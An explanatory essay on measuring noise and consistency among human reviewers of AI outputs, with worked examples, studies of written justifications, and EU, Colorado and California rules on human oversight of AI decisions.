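A decision journal records many judgments by one reviewer, while a noise audit gives several reviewers the same cases and measures how much their judgments vary. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend noise audits in their book *Noise* (2021), which defines noise as unwanted variability in judgments.

Kahneman explained the procedure to Evan Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. An organisation gives the same realistic case to people who do interchangeable work and asks each for a precise answer, such as a sum of money. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, because the audit measures how much the answers differ from each other. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the difference was about 55%.

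When the correct answer is known, the average squared error divides into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is how much the errors vary. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) explains how the book divides noise further. Level noise is the difference in how strict reviewers are on average. Pattern noise is the disagreement about particular cases that remains after accounting for that difference. Part of pattern noise is stable, because people have lasting differences in what worries them. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue.

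Suppose three clinicians rate how dangerous three replies are, from 0 to 10, and a panel of paediatricians later supplies the ratings that the developer treats as correct:

| | Fever reply | Rash reply | Cough reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Clinician B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Clinician C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Panel | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

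- **Bias.** The clinicians' average is 1 point below the panel's rating for every reply, so bias² is 1.
- **Total noise.** For the fever reply, the ratings are 4, 2 and 2 points from their average of 5. The average of the squared distances is (16 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 8. For the other two replies it is 2, so noise² is (8 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 4.
- **Level noise.** The clinicians' own averages are 2, 1 and 1 points from the overall average of 4, so level noise² is (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2.
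- **Pattern noise.** The remaining 2 is pattern noise². Clinician A, for example, is usually 2 points above the group but is 4 points above it on the fever reply.

The mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5, which is also what the nine squared differences from the panel's ratings average.

To find the occasion noise, the clinicians have to rate the same replies again. Suppose three of the nine ratings stay the same, two change by 1 point and four change by 2. The average squared change is (0 + 2 + 16) / 9 = 2. The first and second ratings both contribute random variation to that figure, so occasion noise² is half of it, or 1. That leaves 1 for the stable part of pattern noise. With only nine ratings this division is very rough, and a real audit would need dozens of replies.

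Shared examples of what deserves a 3 or a 9 may reduce level noise, and averaging several ratings reduces occasion noise. Stable pattern noise is harder to deal with because it may not be a fault. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, object that what the book calls stable pattern noise often reflects honest differences of opinion, which people should examine before trying to remove them. For example, Clinician A may know something about dehydration that the others don't.

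Doherty and colleagues also describe a way to start that conversation. In one study, students rated 160 invented job offers, and researchers calculated how much weight each student gave to 19 features of a job. Eleven students later tried to pick out their own weights from those of 40 people, and seven succeeded. The clinicians might recognise their own standards in a table of fitted weights, even if they couldn't have described those standards themselves.

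Discussing a case does not always reduce noise. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts judged disease risks for the sihek, a rare kingfisher, using the IDEA procedure, in which experts make private estimates before and after discussion. From the first round to the second, noise rose for nine of the 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four.

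Noise in human labels also affects how good an AI model appears to be. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers mark sentences such as "He drinks milk" as plausible or implausible. Label noise changed ChatGPT's estimated performance by more than 4%, so a small lead for one model over another could depend on who supplied the labels. Their figures for pattern noise are not comparable with those from other audits, because their preferred formula measures how unevenly disagreement is spread across the sentences. It would give zero if people disagreed equally about every sentence.

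### Blind repeats

In a blind repeat, a reviewer gets an item they have already judged, unmarked and mixed in with new ones. The page looks exactly as it did the first time, without the earlier verdict. The method has long been routine in research on judgment. In a study of university salaries that Doherty and colleagues describe, 42 academics assigned salaries to 175 profiles, 25 of which were repeats.

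The interval has to be long enough for the reviewer to forget the item. A clinician who remembers the fever reply may simply repeat "unsafe", which makes them look more consistent than they are. After the second verdict, the software can prompt the reviewer to record whether the item seemed familiar. The developer should also allow for criteria drift, since some changed verdicts may be improvements.

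Even experts contradict themselves fairly often. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that experienced radiologists disagree with their own earlier reading 20% of the time when they classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. That figure comes from older research. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a recent review, notes that researchers have not yet systematically evaluated noise in medical decisions.

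People who compare AI replies seem to be less consistent than that. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from only 75 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 78%. The range is wider still because the same ten people made all the comparisons. The researchers responded by testing their model only on comparisons where people had marked one reply "much better", for which the repeat rate was 74%.

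Most preference datasets contain too few repeats for anyone to calculate such a rate, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for near-duplicates that the same person had rated. In one, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) had scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In the other, one annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a differently worded, nearly identical request at 0. A developer could return some items to reviewers unchanged and others reworded. If verdicts change more often on the reworded items, reviewers are probably reacting to the wording.

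Estimating a repeat rate of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 independent repeats. Measuring each reviewer separately takes far more. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* finds that noisier data require larger samples for a stable estimate. In its noisiest simulations, most estimates were still unstable with a sample of 300. A small developer may therefore have enough repeats to estimate how consistent its reviewers are as a group, but not enough to tell which reviewers to trust.

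### How inconsistency limits accuracy

A reviewer's ratings consist of a stable part, which comes back when the item does, and a random part, which doesn't. Only the stable part can match how dangerous the replies really are. If the stable part makes up 64% of the variation in a clinician's ratings, the first and second ratings will have a correlation of about 0.64. Then

highest possible correlation with the truth = √(repeat correlation) = √0.64 = 0.80

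The clinician reaches 0.80 only if the stable part of the ratings is perfect. Averaging two ratings from different days would raise the limit to about 0.88, because some of the random variation cancels out.

The accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts is limited, as is the number of choices that a list of extracted principles can match. If their lapses are random, radiologists who contradict a fifth of their own readings would be wrong about 11% of the time, even if their usual reading were always right. A model could match at most about 85% of the "much better" comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, so the 72.8% that the researchers' model matched is better than it looks.

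Inconsistency also makes people seem to disagree more than they do. Doherty and colleagues give a shortened version of the lens equation for two reviewers:

agreement ≈ G × Rs₁ × Rs₂

G measures how similar two reviewers' standards are, and each Rs measures how closely one reviewer follows their own standard. If two clinicians have identical standards (G = 1) but each has an Rs of 0.7, their judgments will have a correlation of only 0.49. A developer who saw only that figure might rewrite the guidelines to resolve a disagreement about standards that doesn't exist. A reviewer's colleagues may even suspect hidden motives, as people did in research cited by Doherty et al. when they couldn't find a consistent policy behind an opponent's judgments.

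*Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* concludes from lens-model research that inconsistency typically limits human judgment more than cognitive bias does. It is therefore worth measuring how consistently reviewers judge the same output when they see it again, although high consistency removes only one limit on accuracy and doesn't guarantee it.

### Consistent mistakes

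Wahid and colleagues give the example of three doctors who outline the same tumour on a scan and all leave out the same part of it. A noise audit would find almost nothing wrong, and blind repeat reviews might also miss the error.

Some projects nevertheless treat consistency as a sign of quality. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), participants chose which actions a robot should take in various scenes and judged 20 of the scenes twice. To reduce random noise while keeping real differences of preference, *RobotEQ 3.0* gave more weight in the combined result to people who made the same choices both times. But an action counts as consistent whenever a participant leaves it unselected twice, so someone who selects almost nothing will score well on consistency.

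Reviewers can come to agree more without becoming more accurate. On the fever reply, the three clinicians gave ratings of 9, 3 and 3, and the panel gave 6. Each clinician was off by 3 points, so the mean squared error was 9. Suppose the developer sees that clinician A is the outlier and retrains A until all three give the reply a 3 on every repeat. Noise on this reply falls from 8 to 0, but bias² rises from 1 to 9, so the error is still 9. The group's average has moved from 1 point below the panel to 3 points below it, and no high rating remains to prompt another look at the reply.

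A developer can guard against this by mixing some replies with planted errors, and some that a panel has already judged, into the same queue as the repeats. If the clinicians become more consistent but catch fewer of the planted errors, the training has taught them to make the same mistake.

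## Records written for auditors and regulators

Reviewers may write differently, and perhaps judge differently, when they know that an auditor or a court could read the record. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself to others accountability. Many organisations assume that it makes people more careful. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that it does so only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that

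- has views they don't know
- wants an accurate answer
- cares more about how they reached the judgment than about a particular result
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability almost always influences decisions, "but it's not always good". People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards its view, which saves them from working out their own. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend themselves. Even under good conditions, extra thought mainly corrects careless errors. It can't supply knowledge that people lack, and it may lead them to use irrelevant details because they are reluctant to ignore anything.

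Suppose the head of safety has complained that the clinicians flag too many harmless replies. A clinician who expects the head of safety to read the file then has a reason to pass the fever reply. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) reports a similar effect among advertising staff in a simulated agency meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

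The findings also show a drawback of locking the first verdict before asking for a reason, because a clinician who has committed to "safe" may then write a defence of it. Asking "What might another clinician object to in this verdict?" could produce a more useful answer than asking "Why?", though nobody seems to have tested this on reviewers of AI outputs.

### Explaining a judgment so that a stranger could repeat it

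*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) tested whether having to explain judgments makes them more accurate. Participants estimated how poisonous invented bugs were, from 0 to 50, using four features such as leg length. They made 250 estimates and learned the right answer after each one. On 20 randomly chosen trials, one group also had to explain the estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. Participants had a higher chance of winning a €50 voucher the better a stranger could do so.

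In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features interacted, so remembering similar bugs worked better than following a simple rule. The researchers expected explanations to get in the way. In the second, with 110 people, the answer was a weighted sum of the features, and they expected explanations to help. Neither prediction came true. These were the average errors on new bugs:

| How the features determined the answer | Group that had to explain | Group that did not |
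|---|---|---|
| They interacted | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| They added up | 6.2 | 5.8 |

The group that explained did slightly worse in both experiments, but the statistical analysis favoured no effect by more than 5 to 1 in the first. In the second, it favoured no effect over an improvement by about 11 to 1.

Immediately after explaining their estimates, people were less confident in them, thinking they were further from the truth by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, but their confidence had recovered on the next trial. A reviewer's stated probability may therefore depend on whether the form asks for it before or after the reason, so a developer should keep the order fixed.

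The most troubling result for an auditor is that the quality of people's explanations had little relation to their accuracy. The correlation was −0.03 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second. A clear rationale may therefore mostly reflect how well the reviewer writes.

Earlier studies found benefits from making people accountable for their reasoning, but Hoffmann and colleagues point out that most compared it with making people accountable for results. The apparent benefit may arise because judging people on results makes them perform worse. Hoffmann and colleagues' own participants were also paid for accuracy and shown the right answer every time, which left less room for explaining their reasoning to improve their judgment. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so the effect on them could be different.

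### The form of an auditor's memo

Financial auditors must document their judgments, and colleagues review what they write. In *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees and Reviewers*, Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) asked auditors to assess a company's control environment, meaning the attitudes and arrangements that are supposed to prevent fraud. They based the case on a real client that had experienced fraud. Each auditor wrote one of three kinds of memo: a supporting memo that defended their conclusion, a balanced memo with evidence on both sides, or a component memo that listed important positive and negative evidence for each part of the task.

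The auditors who wrote component memos were the most inclined to think that the company's controls would prevent fraud, even though this type of memo looks the most thorough and an auditor could check it part by part. Agoglia and colleagues suggest that this happened because most of the evidence about a company is usually positive, even when someone is committing fraud, and going through it part by part draws attention to more of the positive evidence. The type of memo also affected the judgments of the auditors who reviewed the work.

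A review form with separate boxes could have the same effect on the review of the fever reply. The clinician would write something favourable about the dose, the tone and the plain language, then one line about the three-day wait. A second clinician who read only the form would see three strengths and one weakness. If they read the reply before the form, they could at least judge for themselves how serious the weakness is.

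Writing a justification doesn't reliably remove bias. According to *Justification and Self Review* (2009), inexperienced auditors judged the risk of fraud differently depending on how likeable the client was, even when they had to justify their judgment.

### Judges who wrote their reasons first

Courts have relied on written reasons for much longer than AI developers have. American judges sometimes report changing their minds because an opinion "won't write", meaning they can't construct a convincing argument for the result they had intended. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested the idea on serving Chinese judges.

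The judges read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, fatally injuring one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence and, if not, what sentence to give. Some also read that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe. The bribe should not have influenced this decision, because a separate trial would deal with it.

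A third of the judges decided at once. Another third first wrote down reasons that might support each verdict. The rest had to wait at least a minute before deciding. Liu's dissertation, which describes an earlier version of the study with 145 judges, gives these average sentences:

| Before deciding | Without the bribe | With the bribe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
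| Wrote reasons | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Waited a minute | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Writing reasons appeared to remove about three quarters of the bribe's influence. In a second case, the extra fact was a recent theft conviction, which judges were legally required to consider. The conviction added about a year to the sentence whether or not judges wrote reasons first, so writing reasons did not simply make them ignore whatever they had read about the defendant.

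The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With roughly 25 judges in each direct-decision group, the reduction in the bribe's influence was significant only at the 10% level. Waiting worked about as well as writing reasons, so the benefit may come from spending longer on the case. The judges also had to think of reasons for both verdicts, which few review forms require. Their confidence fell from 71.6% to 64.4% when they wrote reasons, much as confidence did in the experiments with bugs.

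A larger Swedish study found a smaller effect. Zenker and colleagues (2018) asked 239 professional and 372 lay judges how far a witness's previous conviction affected his credibility. Giving reasons for and against reduced bias slightly among the professionals but not among the lay judges, although neither group showed much bias to begin with.

It seems to matter who writes the reasons. In a further experiment in Liu's published article, judges delegated the writing, as they often do to their clerks, and this reinforced their biases. Liu and Li (2024) expect a similar problem when a judge decides, an AI drafts reasons to fit the decision and the judge revises them. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed results. A developer who lets a model write the rationale after the verdict should not expect the reviewer's judgment to improve.

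### Mandatory reasons by the hundred million

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain their decisions on a very large scale. They must give users a clear and specific reason for removing or restricting a post. All but the smallest platforms must also send these reasons to a public database, where much of each entry consists of choices from fixed lists, such as the type of violation and whether software made the decision.

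Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined the 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, and that the structure only partly suited what the platforms needed to report. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies.

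The database lets people compare platforms and notice contradictions, which nobody could do with private logs. But an entry that gives a category of violation does not show which words broke the rule. The public entries also leave out the post, so an outsider can't check whether the stated reason was correct. A developer who stored "unsafe: medical advice" for the fever reply and deleted the conversation would have the same problem.

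### What the law requires of human review

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

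Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and users of these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from a crowd. Logs from these systems must identify the people who verified a match, but Article 12 does not require the logs to include their reasons.

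The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Organisations therefore need to check the current text for the date that applies to them.

Colorado has gone further in specifying what counts as evidence of human judgment. Its law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as those in employment, housing, lending and health care. A manager who reads an AI's score before rejecting a job applicant is making such a decision, unlike a clinician who grades chatbot replies for a developer.

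The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provisions. Under Rule 6.2, regulators presume that an AI output materially influenced a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the organisation reviewed it before or during the decision. The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided

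- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and expertise to reach their own conclusion.

Evidence that the organisation made a decision inconsistent with the AI's output can also help rebut the presumption. In an example from Rule 6.3, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews the candidates and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

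The presumption determines whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated. As of 3 December 2026, the rules were not final, and a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge decides a challenge by the AI company xAI.

California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only when a business uses an AI output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan lists three requirements for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A click on "approve" is poor evidence that the reviewer met the first two.

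Under both approaches, AI tools can influence decisions in ways that are hard to document. The Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. But a summary that omits an applicant's best work could affect a decision as much as a low score, and the manager's notes would not show it.

### What a log of approvals can prove

Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 AI outputs, of which 10 are dangerous. One reads carefully. The other rejects every hundredth output without reading any of them, because a perfect approval rate would look suspicious. The developer then adds 20 outputs with planted errors. On average, the results might be as follows:

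| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved out of the original 1,000 | 990 | 990 |
| Dangerous outputs caught, out of 10 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 16 | 0.2 |

The approval rates are identical, and the developer doesn't know the figures in the second row unless someone reviews the outputs again. Only the planted errors reveal the difference, as the dangerous command did in Anthropic's test.

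For the same reason, a few decisions that contradict the AI are weak evidence of independence. An organisation that knows such decisions count in its favour could encourage staff to overrule the AI occasionally, whether or not it was wrong. Overrulings are more convincing if they are concentrated in cases where a separate panel also finds the AI mistaken.

A record of the reviewer's opinion before they saw the AI's output would be stronger evidence. For example, a hiring manager might read a work sample and give it 7 out of 10 at 10:05. The software then shows the AI's score of 4, and the manager lowers the 7 to a 5 at 10:12. This record shows that the manager had formed an independent view and that the AI's score probably influenced the final one. If the manager's scores rarely change after the AI's score appears, the organisation has good evidence that the AI has little influence. The organisation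 should stop calling the review independent if the scores nearly always move towards the AI's.

The log should also record what else the manager opened and how many decisions they had to make that day. A manager with 300 applicants to review in an eight-hour day had 96 seconds for each, which an auditor can compare with the length of the applications.

### Fear of blame

A detailed record can also be used against the person who wrote it. If the clinician passes the fever reply and adds "not sure about the three-day wait", a lawyer for the family could later present the note as proof that the developer knew of the danger. A bare "safe" or a standard phrase such as "reviewed in line with guidelines" would be easier to defend. The clinician therefore has most reason to leave out the doubt, which is the most useful part of the record.

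Judges' written opinions show that official reasons can omit what influenced a decision, though no study appears to have measured how often this happens in AI review. Liu describes an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which a defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics affected judges' verdicts. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned those characteristics. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased result. An auditor who checked only whether the legal argument was sound could easily miss the bias.

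Rules about what a record may contain can hide legitimate influences too. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role. But when Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave judges a realistic case in *Precedents and Chinese Judges*, precedent seemed to influence their decisions significantly, and they spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes. If a review form accepts only reasons that cite the developer's guidelines, a clinician who reacted to the phrase "isn't really herself" will have to find a guideline to cite instead.

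Aviation deals with the fear of blame by giving people a separate place to report problems. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of unsafe situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the regulator that can punish them. The process works like this:

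1. The pilot describes what happened, including their own mistakes.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the pilot to ask for details.
3. They remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database.
4. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

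Protection from a penalty gives pilots a reason to describe doubts and errors that they might leave out of an official record. However, the reports are voluntary, so they can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs, and a pilot who wants that protection may still describe events in a flattering way.

AI developers could set up something similar with an outside organisation. A clinician who approved the fever reply and had doubts that evening could report them to the organisation, which would pass the report to the developer without the clinician's name. The developer could promise not to punish the clinician, but it couldn't stop a court from demanding the report, so protection as strong as the pilots' would need a change in the law.

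Confidential reports could not replace the official record either. Without the clinician's name and the details of the conversation, an auditor can't connect a reported doubt to a particular verdict or check whether it was justified. The developer would still need the signed verdict, the full reply and the time of the review to establish who approved what.
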